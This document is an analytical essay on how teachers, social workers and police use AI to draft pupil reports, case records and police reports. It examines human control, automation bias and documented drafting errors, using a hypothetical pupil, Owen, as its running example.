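# Human dependence on AI in writing reports, keeping records and judging people

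## What reports and records are for, and what it means to control them

Teachers, social workers, police officers and doctors spend much of their time writing about other people. They produce evaluative records, documents that describe or judge a person and that others later rely on, such as a school report, a child's care record or a police report. Each one goes out in the name of a signatory, whom others hold responsible for it. Signatories used to write these records themselves, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce an AI draft, a text for a person to check, edit and sign. In a 2026 YouGov survey of 1,033 UK teachers, 39% of those who use AI said they write pupil reports with it and only 8% said they mark or grade with it, according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*. A report is a judgement,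 as a grade is, but many teachers seem to regard it as paperwork.

### From the classroom to the next reader

Headteachers in England must send parents a written report on their child by the end of the summer term. The government's guidance, *School reports on pupil performance*, lists the contents: general progress, achievements (with strengths and developmental needs), the attendance record, and how to arrange to discuss the report with a teacher. Primary teachers spend more than 15 hours on average writing these reports, according to Teacher Tapp's *The 2024–25 School Report Is In*, or about half an hour per child in a class of 30.

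Most of what the teacher draws on in that half hour comes from earlier in the year. Suppose one of the 30 is a nine-year-old called Owen. Since September his teacher has observed that he reads well and goes quiet in group work, and she has noted some of this in a mark book and in a line written after parents' evening. In June she has to judge what it amounts to, including whether he is shy, bored or still upset about a falling-out in March. She then puts her judgment into words ("Owen is finding his voice in group work"), checks that she has the right child and the right marks, and signs the report. His parents read it, next year's teacher reads it before meeting him, and a psychologist may read it years later.

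Reporting on a social worker's visit and reporting on a police stop involve the same seven steps: observing, noting, judging, wording, checking, signing and later use by others. The stakes at the last step vary widely. The legal scholar Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it shapes charging, pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy.

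An AI draft can replace some of the writer's thinking as well as the wording, because people often find out what they think while they are trying to write it down.

### Three jobs of a record

The obvious purpose of a record is to inform a reader. Owen's parents want to know how he is getting on, and a prosecutor wants to know what happened at the roadside. An AI draft can do this well. It is written in full sentences and in the expected order, unlike some reports that people write late at night.

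A record informs best when it adds something the reader could not get elsewhere. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2024) makes this point about Draft One, a product that turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a first-person police report. The recording and the officer's memory are two separate pieces of evidence. If the report merely reworks the recording, the court has one piece of evidence and a summary of it, and both may leave out whether a man seemed frightened or hostile to the officer.

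Writing a record also makes the writer think the case through. Stanley, drawing on Ferguson, describes report writing as "internal mental discipline" for police, because having to write down their reasons for a stop or a search repeatedly reminds officers of the legal limits on their power. Supervisors then read the reports to find officers who do not know those limits or do not observe them. Similarly, the teacher has to decide why Owen goes quiet before she can finish her sentence about group work. She may realize that she does not know and ask him. If a draft already contains a plausible sentence, writing the report no longer prompts her to ask.

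Finally, a record ties a named person to a judgement. School reports in England must include details of how parents can discuss them with a teacher, which makes sense only if some teacher can explain what the report says and why. Ferguson contrasts a narrow view of the police report, as just a means of conveying information, with a broader view, in which officers also use it to account for what they did with their power. A machine that conveys information faster is a plain improvement on the narrow view, but on the broader view it matters a good deal who wrote the report.

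This may overstate how much thought went into reports before AI. Mary Fan, reviewing Ferguson's article for the legal journal Jotwell in 2025, points out that police reports sounded numbingly alike long before AI, because officers pasted in boilerplate and changed the names and dates. One department that adopted Draft One had trouble telling its AI-generated reports from the rest, since officers mixed AI text with text they had produced the usual way. Where reports were already boilerplate, AI drafting can't remove much thought, because little went into them. But readers can usually recognise boilerplate and discount it, whereas an AI draft about Owen mentions his reading and his times tables, so it reads as though somebody had thought about him even if nobody did.

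### How much of the work the AI does

The signature on a police report looks the same however much AI contributed. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes products that draft reports from facts officers type in, from their spoken answers to questions, or, in one case, from a body-camera recording with no other input from the officer. In every case, the officer then checks the draft, makes any changes and signs it. Owen's report could be written in any of these ways.

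| What the AI does | Owen's report | What the teacher supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Polishes the wording | It corrects the grammar of her finished text and softens one blunt phrase | Everything except the finish |
| Expands her points | She types "strong reader, quiet in groups since March, tables shaky" and gets a paragraph | The points and their weight |
| Summarises data or a recording | It writes up his marks and attendance, or a recorded meeting with his parents | The source material |
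| Proposes the judgement | It concludes that he is below expectations in mathematics and suggests a target | A yes, a no or an amendment |
| Issues the document unread | The text goes to his parents under her name | Her name |

AI note-takers, also called ambient scribes, transcribe a recorded conversation and write a summary or an official document from the transcript.

The largest drop in the table is between expanding and summarising. When the AI expands the teacher's notes, she has already chosen what matters about Owen, but when it summarises his data, the AI makes that choice and gives her a finished paragraph.

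Some teachers seem to sense this. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, about what work they would hand over to AI. Of the seven whose positions on report-card comments were clear, four accepted a draft that they would edit, two wanted only ideas or checking, and one wanted no AI. None accepted near-final text. The sample is tiny, and the researchers relied on what teachers said without watching them work. The explanation is more useful than the counts. Teachers delegated work when a standard outside the model defined a correct result and they could check the result against it. One teacher, for example, checked a generated twelve-question test paper against the textbook and found that only three or four questions matched.

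Farooq and colleagues identify the teacher's own knowledge of a pupil's progress as the standard for checking a comment on that pupil. Checking therefore depends on the earlier steps. A teacher who has observed Owen and made up her mind about him can compare the draft with her own judgment. If she took her judgment from the draft, she can still check the spelling and the marks, but she has nothing independent to check the rest against.

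### Two conditions for control

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), argues that this is not enough. The paper is mainly about weapons, where a person whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. It proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, both meant to apply well beyond weapons.

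Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. A system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", so that its behavior changes when those reasons change. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would have believed something different had the facts been different. They illustrate it with an image classifier that correctly sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by tracking the snow in the background of the wolf pictures instead of the animals. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

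For a record, the factual half of tracking comes down to two conditionals:

- If a statement about Owen were false, the report would not contain it.
- If something about Owen were true and important, the report would contain it.

A fabrication, a statement in the draft that nothing in the source material supports, is a typical breach of the first, and an omission of something that mattered is a breach of the second. The system must also track people's reasons as well as the facts. If the teacher had concluded that Owen was silent because of grief and not shyness, the report would have to be different.

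The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the developers of a report-writing tool know that it invents details but assume that teachers will catch them, while the teachers know that they will have to answer for the reports but believe the tool does not invent details. The condition is not met, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

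The account leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may track the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. A report could then follow the headteacher's policy on tone and bear no relation to what the class teacher thinks of Owen. That isn't good enough for an evaluative record, because readers take the judgement to be the signatory's. The signatory's reasons must therefore be among those that shape the text.

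Writers also disagree about which of the teacher's reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the argument that they must be normative, meaning that they bear on what ought to happen and don't just move the user. On that view, the teacher's wish to be finished on a Sunday night would not count, however well a tool responds to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are more permissive about bad motives. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack meets both their conditions for control, and is culpable for that reason. By the same logic, a teacher who dictates a spiteful report is in full control of it and therefore answerable for it, though the report may still be a bad one.

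### Three teachers

Suppose Owen's teacher has the AI write his report from his marks and attendance, and signs it without reading it. The report may be accurate. But it relies on the mark book, much as the classifier relied on the snow, so it will be wrong when the mark book doesn't reflect how Owen is doing. One of the teachers whom Farooq and colleagues interviewed ran an AI analysis of his students' marks, but refused to let its forecast settle the grade of a student who had been in hospital, because the analysis didn't take the illness into account. Owen's teacher has no chance to make that kind of correction if he signs the report without reading it.

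Tracing gives a less clear answer in her case. If she knows how the tool works and knows that parents will come to her, she may technically meet the condition, and she is certainly to blame if the report is wrong, just as a driver too drunk to steer is still responsible for getting drunk. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies a stricter form of tracing to AI-assisted writing, under which the person must have understood the text itself and must endorse it as their own. She does not meet that condition. The stricter form seems right for a document whose purpose is to have someone vouch for its contents.

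A better model would fabricate less, and with fuller data it would omit less, but it could not base the report on her view of Owen, because she never formed one.

The teacher who edits a draft is the hard case, and probably the common one. If she already had a view of Owen before opening the draft and changes whatever doesn't fit it, the report tracks her reasons about as well as if she had typed it herself. If she starts from the draft and corrects what looks wrong, she protects the first conditional much better than the second, because she can see a false sentence and delete it, but nothing in the draft prompts her to add the falling-out in March.

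But requiring a finished view in advance would be too strict. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), which applies the idea of meaningful human control to creative work with AI, observes that a creator's reasons often form while comparing, rejecting and revising outputs. A teacher may read "Owen lacks confidence", think "no, that's wrong, he's confident with adults", and understand him better as a result. The draft has then prompted real thinking. She needs to be able to reject the sentence and take the report in another direction, and to know Owen well enough to recognize when she should.

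The teacher who dictates every point most easily meets both conditions. Every claim in the report came from her, so a different view would have produced a different report, and she can explain each line to the pupil's parents. Stanley recommends something similar for police: officers record a spoken account, software transcribes and tidies it, and the department keeps the audio with the report. The teacher still has to read the result, because the software can change "quiet in groups" to "reluctant to participate", which is a different criticism.

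### Reliance, dependence and loss of control

None of these teachers need be dependent on AI. Reliance just means using the tool in the expectation that it will do its part, as people rely on calculators. It turns into dependence when giving the tool up has become costly or impossible, because people have arranged skill, time or staffing around it. Loss of control, for a record, means that the text no longer answers to the signatory's reasons or that nobody who understood it stands behind it. (In AI safety the phrase usually refers to something larger, AI systems operating outside anyone's control.)

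Dependence on AI and loss of control can occur separately. A school might stop setting aside days for report writing, so that no teacher could meet the deadline without AI. Its teachers would then be dependent, but they would still be in control if they dictated every point. A teacher who signs an AI draft without reading it on a bad evening has lost control of that report, but she could go back to writing her own the next day.

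Three psychological terms describe how people move from harmless reliance into either condition. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or overlook what it missed, without checking enough oneself. Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgement. For example, a teacher who has read "lacks confidence" then judges Owen's year from that starting point. Deskilling is losing an ability through lack of practice.

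Automation bias and anchoring can make a signatory lose control of a report in a single sitting, while deskilling takes longer and increases dependence. Some researchers fear that these losses will add up until people in critical sectors can no longer oversee the systems they work with. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for effects on individuals as early but growing, and calls such society-wide consequences "highly speculative".

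## How pupil reports are written with AI

Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* found that 55% of primary teachers in England who use AI write reports with it. Only lesson planning is a more common use. In New Zealand, *Ready or not* (2026), by the Education Review Office, the national school inspectorate, found that 36% of primary teachers and 26% of secondary teachers use AI for reporting to parents. Primary teachers probably have more to gain, because they usually report on several aspects of a child's development, while a secondary teacher may cover only one subject.

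These figures cover very different practices. A teacher may have thought hard about a pupil and want help with the wording, or may have thirty reports to write from a spreadsheet by a deadline. Three methods are common, and they differ mainly in how much the teacher decides before the model writes.

### Spreadsheets, bullet points and dictation

In the quickest method, a teacher exports a spreadsheet of grades, targets and attendance from the school's database, pastes it into a prompt that sets the length and tone, and gets back a paragraph for each pupil. She reads the paragraphs, fixes what looks wrong and signs them. Teachers made judgements earlier in the year when they gave marks and effort codes, but nobody has decided what these show overall. The model does that, because it can't write about a pupil without selecting what to put first and what to call a concern.

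Other teachers judge the pupil themselves and use AI to write up their notes. *New Era* (2025), a review of AI by the Welsh inspectorate Estyn, describes visits to several schools where staff typed key phrases or bullet points about a pupil, had the AI expand them into a narrative, and edited the result.

Bullet points can list facts separately, but prose has to connect them. If Owen's teacher gives a model the notes "quiet in groups since March" and "tables shaky", it may well write that his quietness has held back his mathematics, even though she never linked the two. When she checks the draft, she has to look at every "because" and "although" as well as the facts, and such small words are easy to miss.

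In The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, a teacher with dozens of senior pupils to report on described dictating the reports to ChatGPT. With a pupil's exam results to hand, the teacher spends two or three minutes saying everything there is to say about that pupil, and ChatGPT turns it into a report. It leaves out the ums and ahs, and if the teacher says C and then corrects it to B, it keeps only the B. In theory, reports for a class of 30 take an hour and a half this way, instead of a few days fitted around other commitments.

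Here the teacher has formed a view and spoken it aloud, probably in more detail than she would have typed. The model then shortens what she said. Three minutes of speech is around 400 words, so if the report is shorter than that, the model selects which of her remarks to keep. Speaking for three minutes about each of thirty pupils would take the whole estimated hour and a half, leaving no time to read the drafts. At two minutes each, she would have one minute to read each report.

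Owen's falling-out in March shows the difference between the methods. It isn't in the spreadsheet, so a report based on the export will include it only if his teacher remembers to add it afterwards. She may or may not include it in her bullet points, but she will probably mention it if she talks about him for three minutes.

### A biology pupil over three terms

The most instructive published example of the spreadsheet method comes from *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024), an independent report on work for the UK Department for Education. In October 2023, more than 60 teachers, data scientists and education experts spent two days trying out AI on school tasks, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An annex reproduces some of their prompts and the outputs.

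In one test, they asked the model to compare a pupil's performance across three terms and pick out key points for a teacher who had not taught the pupil before. They gave it these data:

| Biology | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target grade | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Predicted grade | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Effort | E1 | E2 | E3 |
| Homework on time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attendance | 94.2% | 91% | 92.3% |

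They also told it that grades run from 1 (bad) to 9 (great). They did not tell it what the effort codes meant.

The model returned five points. It treated E1 as the highest effort and E3 as the lowest, and suggested that declining effort could explain the fall in the predicted grade. That is a reasonable guess, but if the school's scale runs the other way, the pupil tried harder every term while the predicted grade fell, and needs quite different help.

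It then suggested that the late homework in term 3 might also have contributed to the decline. This can't be right, because the predicted grade had already dropped by term 2, when homework was still on time, and didn't change in term 3.

The model's overall verdict was that the pupil "seems to be a high achiever in Biology", because the grades were consistently above target. But the target was only a 4, and a predicted 5 is the middle of a nine-point scale. The grades were also only forecasts, yet the model wrote that in term 1 the pupil "exceeded the target grade by 2 points".

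Some smaller shifts matter just as much. The model called 91% attendance "relatively high", although it had nothing to compare the figure with and 91% means missing about one day in eleven. It described homework that was not on time as "missed homework". It first suggested only that effort "could" explain the lower prediction, but by the final point it presented the "decreasing trend in effort" as fact, based on a guess about what E3 stood for.

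Anyone who had taught this pupil could quickly correct most of the summary, because she would know what the codes mean and might know that the class started a harder topic in January. But the summary was for a teacher who had never met the pupil and had no knowledge of her own to check it against. That teacher would begin the year expecting a high achiever who had stopped trying, though the data don't establish either claim.

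### An invented change of target

The same annex contains an outright fabrication from a test of end-of-year reports. The pupil had the best possible behaviour score, a grade of 6 against a target of 5, and a perfect homework record. The model wrote that the target had "recently been adjusted" to a 5, and presented this as a sign that the pupil needed to improve. Nothing in the input mentioned an adjustment. The report ended by saying that, with continued effort, the pupil could reach the target, which the pupil had already exceeded by a grade.

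The instructions probably contributed. They called for the pupil's "target grade or new target grade", which hints at a change, and they required the report to cover what the pupil had found challenging, although the input contained nothing about that. The input did mention that the pupil didn't seem interested in certain topics. The finished report said the pupil found those topics difficult, which might well lead parents to hire a tutor for a child who was bored.

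Teachers at the event used GPT-3.5 to write end-of-year reports, either from assessment data alone or from a teacher's written feedback. The model summarised text about behaviour reasonably well, but they considered the reports from assessment data alone unusable because these reflected too little of the teacher's professional judgement. The teachers scored report writing between 1 and 2 out of 5 on every criterion.

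School leaders at the same event rated how likely they were to use AI for letters and news items for parents, and the average was 5 out of 5. One sample item, about a charity samosa sale, described corridors filled with "the tantalising aroma of these delicious treats". The notes it was based on didn't mention an aroma. That invention harmed nobody, but a similar one in a school report would be a claim about a child.

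### What a newer model would get right

Several of these faults are specific to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date. A current model should detect that homework in term 3 can't explain a drop in term 2. It should be much less likely to report a change of target that never happened, or to describe a predicted 5 out of 9 as high achievement. It may also flag that E3 is undefined, though a school could fix that with any model by adding a one-line definition to the prompt.

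No model can work out from those fifteen entries why the predicted grade fell. The pupil may have struggled with a topic, changed seats, lost a grandparent, or had a generous teacher in term 1. A good model would write that the predicted grade dropped by one after the first term and stayed there, that the effort code changed each term, that homework was late in the third term, and that the reason is unknown. This would be better than the summary in the annex, but it would only restate the table, and the new teacher would still have to ask someone why the grade fell.

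Schools also tend to ask for more than the input supports. The fabricated report came from a request for 200 words with recommendations for improvement. If the input supports only 40 words, the model has to fill the other 160. A better model will fill them with harmless advice that would suit almost anyone, so the report will contain nothing made up but will still have very little to do with the pupil.

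Privacy rules can leave the AI with even less information about a pupil. Schools in New Zealand that have rules on data and AI commonly tell teachers not to enter names, photographs, assessment information or other sensitive data, according to ERO. A teacher who followed that strictly couldn't use the spreadsheet method in a public chatbot. NFER's *AI – help or hindrance?* describes an earlier guide for teachers that advised against writing pupil reports with ChatGPT, partly because of privacy. A teacher who removes everything sensitive may also remove what explains a pupil's year, such as a bereavement or Owen's falling-out.

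A school can get around this by running its own tool. *MyReports* (Hack and Dinsey, 2025) describes one that teachers, school leaders and IT staff designed together. It turns teachers' notes into prose, runs locally, and keeps the data out of model training. Most schools are far from doing this. Only 28% of the school leaders ERO surveyed had a data privacy policy for teachers' use of AI, and Estyn found that many staff in Wales were unsure what counts as personal data.

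### When AI supplies the marks as well

So far the marks in the spreadsheet have come from a teacher, but they may increasingly come from AI. Estimates of how many teachers mark with AI vary widely. YouGov found that 8% of UK teachers who use AI mark with it, while Wespieser gives 46% for England and adds that this use is more limited in depth. In New Zealand, ERO found that 22% use AI for marking and feedback.

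AI marking has improved since the 2023 tests, when GPT-4 could usually rank pupils' essays but often got their level wrong against real standards. Its individual feedback was worse, and much of it looked convincing at first but was almost entirely inaccurate. In 2025, No More Marking ran two AI projects. The company is known for comparative judgement, in which judges repeatedly pick the better of two pieces of work and their choices are combined into a ranking. Davies, in *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool*, reports the company's headline finding that AI is highly effective at judging student writing. The company is judging its own product, but the finding is plausible because the older models were best at ranking.

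Some American schools use AI to evaluate both academic and soft skills for report cards that replace the usual A to F grades, according to The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026). Soft skills such as working well with others are much harder to define than the quality of an essay, and rating them is much closer to judging the child's character.

If AI marks are accurate, they make a report more reliable in one respect, because they don't depend on what time of day the teacher marks an essay. But when one AI marks Owen's writing and another uses the spreadsheet method to turn the marks into a report, the report can reach his parents before any adult has read his work. His teacher can review the marks, although seeing a suggested mark tends to move her own mark closer to it.

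### What schools and inspectors have found

Schools that write reports with AI mostly speak well of it. The British School in Tokyo started with ten volunteers from its secondary school and the next term extended the scheme to all teaching staff who write reports, offering briefings, optional training sessions and one-to-one help. In *Supporting not replacing*, Murtaza, the deputy head of secondary, calls the first trials successful and argues that AI used thoughtfully can free up time, build confidence and strengthen reflective practice. Starting small was sensible, but people who volunteer for a trial are likely to be keen and careful, so their success doesn't predict how reluctant colleagues will use the tool when a deadline is close.

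Hack and Dinsey report that the in-house tool MyReports produced tens of thousands of reports in two years and cut writing time by up to 40%. That figure is the best case, not the average, but the saving is believable because the tool does the typing and polishing while the teacher still writes the notes.

Teachmate (2026), which sells a similar tool, says more than 2 million reports have been written with it. It quotes an executive headteacher who comments on over 300 reports every summer. She used the tool to support the teachers' comments, adjust the tone and personalise the text, and found the results as good as her own. No head can know 300 children well, and heads' comments were often formulaic before AI. But if her comment draws on a class teacher's comment that AI drafted, parents will see two signatures and reasonably assume that two people have assessed their child.

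Records for pupils with additional needs carry higher stakes. Estyn presents Eirias High School in Wales as an example of effective practice, and reports that the coordinator for these pupils uses AI to summarise meeting notes, write one-page pupil profiles and help prepare referrals to mental health services. The coordinator knows the pupils, but the people who read a referral usually don't, so they are in the same position as the biology pupil's new teacher.

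Inspectorates in three countries have looked at AI in schools, and the evidence for their findings is weaker than the agreement between them suggests. Estyn reports that Welsh teachers consistently described substantial workload savings, including on reports. It chose the 21 schools it visited because they used AI, and it warns that the 324 people who answered its survey were mostly interested in AI and positive about it. For *‘The biggest risk is doing nothing’* (2025), Ofsted interviewed only leaders, at 21 English schools and colleges that had adopted AI early. Peters's (2025) summary for computing teachers, *The Biggest Risk Is Doing Nothing*, lists drafting reports among the uses there. The leaders were all enthusiasts, and some had not yet worked out how to evaluate AI's impact.

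ERO has the broadest evidence, with survey answers from 859 teachers, 472 school leaders, 889 parents and 1,587 students. It found that teachers mostly use AI as a drafting tool, to write a first version of a report, adjust the tone, or reword feedback more clearly. Some liked the time it saved, while others worried about generic text and having to check it. Only 28% of leaders had a policy on how teachers may use AI in their teaching, and another 41% were developing one.

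None of the three reviews compared AI-drafted reports with teachers' own to see which described the child better. They show that teachers who use AI for reports feel it saves time, and that few schools have settled rules for it. Inspections may not add much evidence either. Ofsted's inspectors won't directly evaluate AI tools or their use, although they will take AI into account when they come across it.

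Ysgol Cae Top, another of Estyn's examples, draws an unusually clear line between using AI for wording and using it for judgement. Its headteacher has published a statement on how the school uses AI, so parents can see what the school has promised. According to the statement, staff enter no personal data about pupils or colleagues, and the school does not use AI to assess pupils or track their progress.

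### Saving time and evening out the prose

Workload is the strongest argument for using AI. Primary teachers spend much of their report-writing time finding new ways to say something they have already said twenty times. Welsh teachers told Estyn that starting from an AI draft let them concentrate on what the report said and whether it was accurate, instead of on the wording. If teachers use the time they save this way, AI improves the report.

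Schools could also write less. The Key's *5 tips to reduce your pupil report workload* mentions AI and comment banks (collections of ready-made sentences), but its first suggestion is to cut the written comments. Subject teachers would give grades for behaviour, classwork and homework, perhaps with a target, and one teacher would write a general comment. Some schools had already reduced their comments before the 2023 tests. If parents don't need a paragraph on each subject, it is better to drop it than to have AI write it. Parents who do need one presumably want to know what the teacher thinks, and AI can save her time only on putting that into words.

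AI can also make reports clearer and fairer. Some teachers write well and others don't, and pupils don't choose their teachers. Owen's parents may receive a vivid page while the parents of a boy in the next class receive four dull lines, because his teacher finds writing hard or had already written twenty-seven other reports. AI gives both families readable prose, which matters when they have to decide whether to worry.

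AI evens out the quality of the writing, but not how well each teacher knows the child, and it can hide that difference. From the four flat lines, the boy's parents could at least tell that they should ask for a meeting. AI also evens out the writing better in some languages than in others. Staff in a few Welsh-medium schools complained to Estyn about the poor quality of AI output in Welsh.

### Reflection and sameness

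Lucie Lindsay, a deputy principal in New Zealand, sets out the objections in *Using AI to write school reports* (2025), a short piece for FLANZ, an association of educators. She argues that writing a report lets teachers reflect on a pupil's progress and recommend ways to support it, and that teachers who skip the writing lose part of their professional growth.

The Welsh teachers say they still do the reflecting and leave only the wording to AI. Whether this is convincing depends on what they give the AI. A teacher who talks about one pupil for three minutes has reflected on him at least as much as one who types a paragraph, but a teacher who exports her mark book hasn't reflected at all. Bullet points may or may not have thought behind them, since "good reader, quiet" takes five seconds to type either way.

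Lindsay also worries that AI may use generic phrases and miss context, such as when a pupil has overcome a great deal to reach average results and deserves a report that celebrates it. Ofsted's review of earlier research found a related concern that AI tools may produce similar outputs whatever the students' needs. Defenders can fairly reply that comment banks were generic too. The teacher in The Herald dictates so that every report will be unique, and the executive head found her AI-assisted comments "not at all repetitive".

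But two reports can use different words and still tell parents the same thing. A model can easily find thirty ways to say that a pupil is making steady progress and should contribute more in class. A better test is whether parents could pick out their child's report with the names removed. That depends on what the teacher put in, so a newer model can vary the phrasing without making the reports any easier to tell apart. The problem is worse for references. Some secondary school leaders told ERO that they draft scholarship testimonials with AI, which keeps the workload down and the messaging consistent, but consistency is of little use to a scholarship panel trying to tell applicants apart.

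### What parents and pupils think

Finally, Lindsay writes that parents take a report to be the teacher's own view, so using AI without telling them could mislead them and damage the report's credibility.

Parents don't seem to mind much if teachers draft reports with AI. UK government research in 2024 found English parents and pupils largely comfortable with teachers using AI. Their main concern was that teachers, as well as pupils, would rely on it too much. Their views shifted back and forth during the sessions as they heard new information and other people's opinions, so this comfort may not be very firm.

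Many parents in New Zealand are comfortable with AI helping teachers to write reports, as long as the teacher uses professional judgement and reviews the result carefully. The parents ERO spoke to also broadly support teachers using AI to find patterns and trends in achievement data, but they do not want AI to assess individual students. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a report from the spreadsheet method, because the parent sees only a paragraph and can't tell whether the judgement that Owen lacks confidence came from the teacher or the model.

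American parents are warier. The Hill's *Parents losing trust in AI as schools ramp up usage* reports that a 2025 poll by PDK, an educators' association, found them uncomfortable with AI software receiving personal information such as their children's grades, a concern that applies directly to exported data. Education Week (2025) reported that the poll covered 1,005 adults and that public support had fallen most for teachers using AI to prepare lesson plans. It didn't help that schools explained so little, and in a later survey, 47% of parents said their child's school had given them no information about its AI policy, according to Education Week (2026).

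The obvious remedy is to tell parents, and the teachers who tested AI reports in 2023 already thought that reports should carry a notice about AI use. But a notice could harm the school, since school leaders told ERO that recognisably AI-generated messages can undermine trust. A one-line notice also doesn't show whether the teacher dictated every point or pasted in a spreadsheet. Parents would learn more from a sentence on how the teacher used the AI.

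Pupils may care more than their parents about whether AI drafts their reports. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching. Students felt less motivated to learn and found AI-assisted classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. The trial concerned lessons, so it doesn't show how pupils would react to an AI-drafted report. But a report is more personal than a lesson, and children as young as nine can read their own.

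## How AI turns recorded conversations into official records

An AI note-taker works from a recorded conversation, whereas AI that drafts school reports works from what a teacher typed, dictated or entered in a mark book. If Owen's teacher recorded her meeting with his parents, she could have a written summary minutes after they left, without taking any notes. Social workers and police officers already do this with far more serious conversations. Parker reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that 85 UK councils were using one such tool in 2025. The appeal is easy to see, since by her account social workers spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they help.

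### From the microphone to the case file

A conversation becomes an official record in five stages: recording, speech recognition, selection, fitting to a template, and copying into the case system. Each stage can lose information, add to it or change its meaning.

An audio recording leaves out what people do and anything they say once the recorder is off. If Owen's father stares at the floor when the teacher asks how things are at home, the recording contains only a short pause. If Owen's mother mentions in the corridor that he sleeps badly, after the teacher has switched off the recorder, her comment is missing. Recordings also pick up background noise, which can end up in the report. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes how a Disney film playing in the background led an AI to write in a police report from Heber City, Utah, that an officer had turned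 into a frog.

Recording can also change the conversation. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from the Scottish children's care centre CELCIS, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, described children who were uncomfortable with the device because of bad experiences in police interviews. Social workers told his team that they would not record people with paranoia or schizophrenia. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a care law organisation, some workers never record anyone and instead dictate or type their own notes into the tool later. The draft then rests on the worker's account of the visit rather than the family's own words, but the worker has at least had to decide what to say.

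Next, speech recognition software turns the sound into a transcript. It looks for words that fit both the sound and the surrounding words. When the sound is faint, it relies more on what people usually say. Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* reports a warning about this from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE. Some tools use language models to fill gaps left by poor audio or long silences, and she argues that their makers have thereby accepted a risk of fabrication "as a design choice". In a conversation with a frightened child, the software may insert words into a long silence that may be the most important part of the conversation.

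Transcripts can also attribute one person's words to another, as NYU warns researchers who use these tools. If Owen's mother says "I can't cope with him" and the transcript attributes the line to his father, every later stage will repeat the mistake. Parker (2025) notes in *Transcribing trust* that newer models transcribe far more accurately than older ones. But Bruff pointed to academic evidence that the tools can do worse with people with certain accents or speech impediments, and with people whose first language isn't English. All three are common among the families social workers visit.

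The third stage removes most of the conversation. An hour of talk comes to around 8,000 words, so a language model writing a 500-word record leaves out about fifteen words in every sixteen. Some cutting is necessary because nobody wants to read the whole transcript, but it can remove important details. Suppose Owen's mother mentions the falling-out in March in passing, between a complaint about school dinners and a question about the summer trip. His teacher would recognise its importance because she has wondered for months why he went quiet. The model has only the transcript to go on, and may omit the falling-out because it takes up less space there than the dinners.

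The model then fits what it has selected to a template, such as an assessment form with headings for risks, the child's views and agreed actions. This can lead it to write something under a heading even when the conversation supplied nothing relevant. Filling in the template also turns loose remarks into firm statements. If a grandmother says "he could always come to me for a bit", the model may record this under "agreed actions" as a plan to explore a placement with her.

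Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that his council's tool, Magic Notes, is in its crudest terms a Dictaphone with a typewriter built in. That describes the transcript fairly, but he said the tool also produces a list of actions after two people have talked for an hour in a supervision session, which requires inferring what they agreed to do. Councils seem to find it hard to tell transcription from inference, and *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports that they want help with this. The briefing, written for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, draws on discussions with suppliers and a meeting of 54 people from the sector, so it records what worries them but not how often it happens.

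Finally, the worker corrects the draft and pastes it into the case system, where the AI's words look the same as text written by people. Lefley says some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard, so a parent who later denies saying something may have no recording to check. Police officers who use Draft One also copy its text into their reports, and EFF, a digital-rights group, found that the software keeps no copy of the draft.

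### What social workers found in their drafts

The Ada Lovelace Institute published the fullest study of these tools in social work in February 2026. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, mostly with social workers who had used the tools. They also spoke to technical experts and to managers who buy and evaluate the tools, then sorted the responses by theme.

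Parker writes that the social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools. Most felt they saved time, from a couple of minutes here and there to hours a week. Some said they were working roughly nine-to-five hours for the first time in years. One used the time to message children on WhatsApp and ask how school had gone, which she saw as better care than the contact the law required of her. Neurodivergent workers could find the tools especially helpful.

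Even the enthusiasts had seen errors. One draft described a person as having symptoms of suicidal ideation, although nobody had discussed it in the recorded conversation. The worker noticed and deleted it. Otherwise, the person's file would have contained a warning that other professionals would feel bound to act on, and that a court might later consider when deciding whether a parent could keep a child. Other drafts contained misspelt names or the names of the wrong people.

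Some errors involved no false statements. Bruff gave the example of a document that mentioned the weather or somebody's pets, which had come up in the conversation, when it should have been about parents whose intense arguments were distressing their child. A hurried reader would get the wrong idea of that home, and a worker who checked the draft sentence by sentence would find nothing false.

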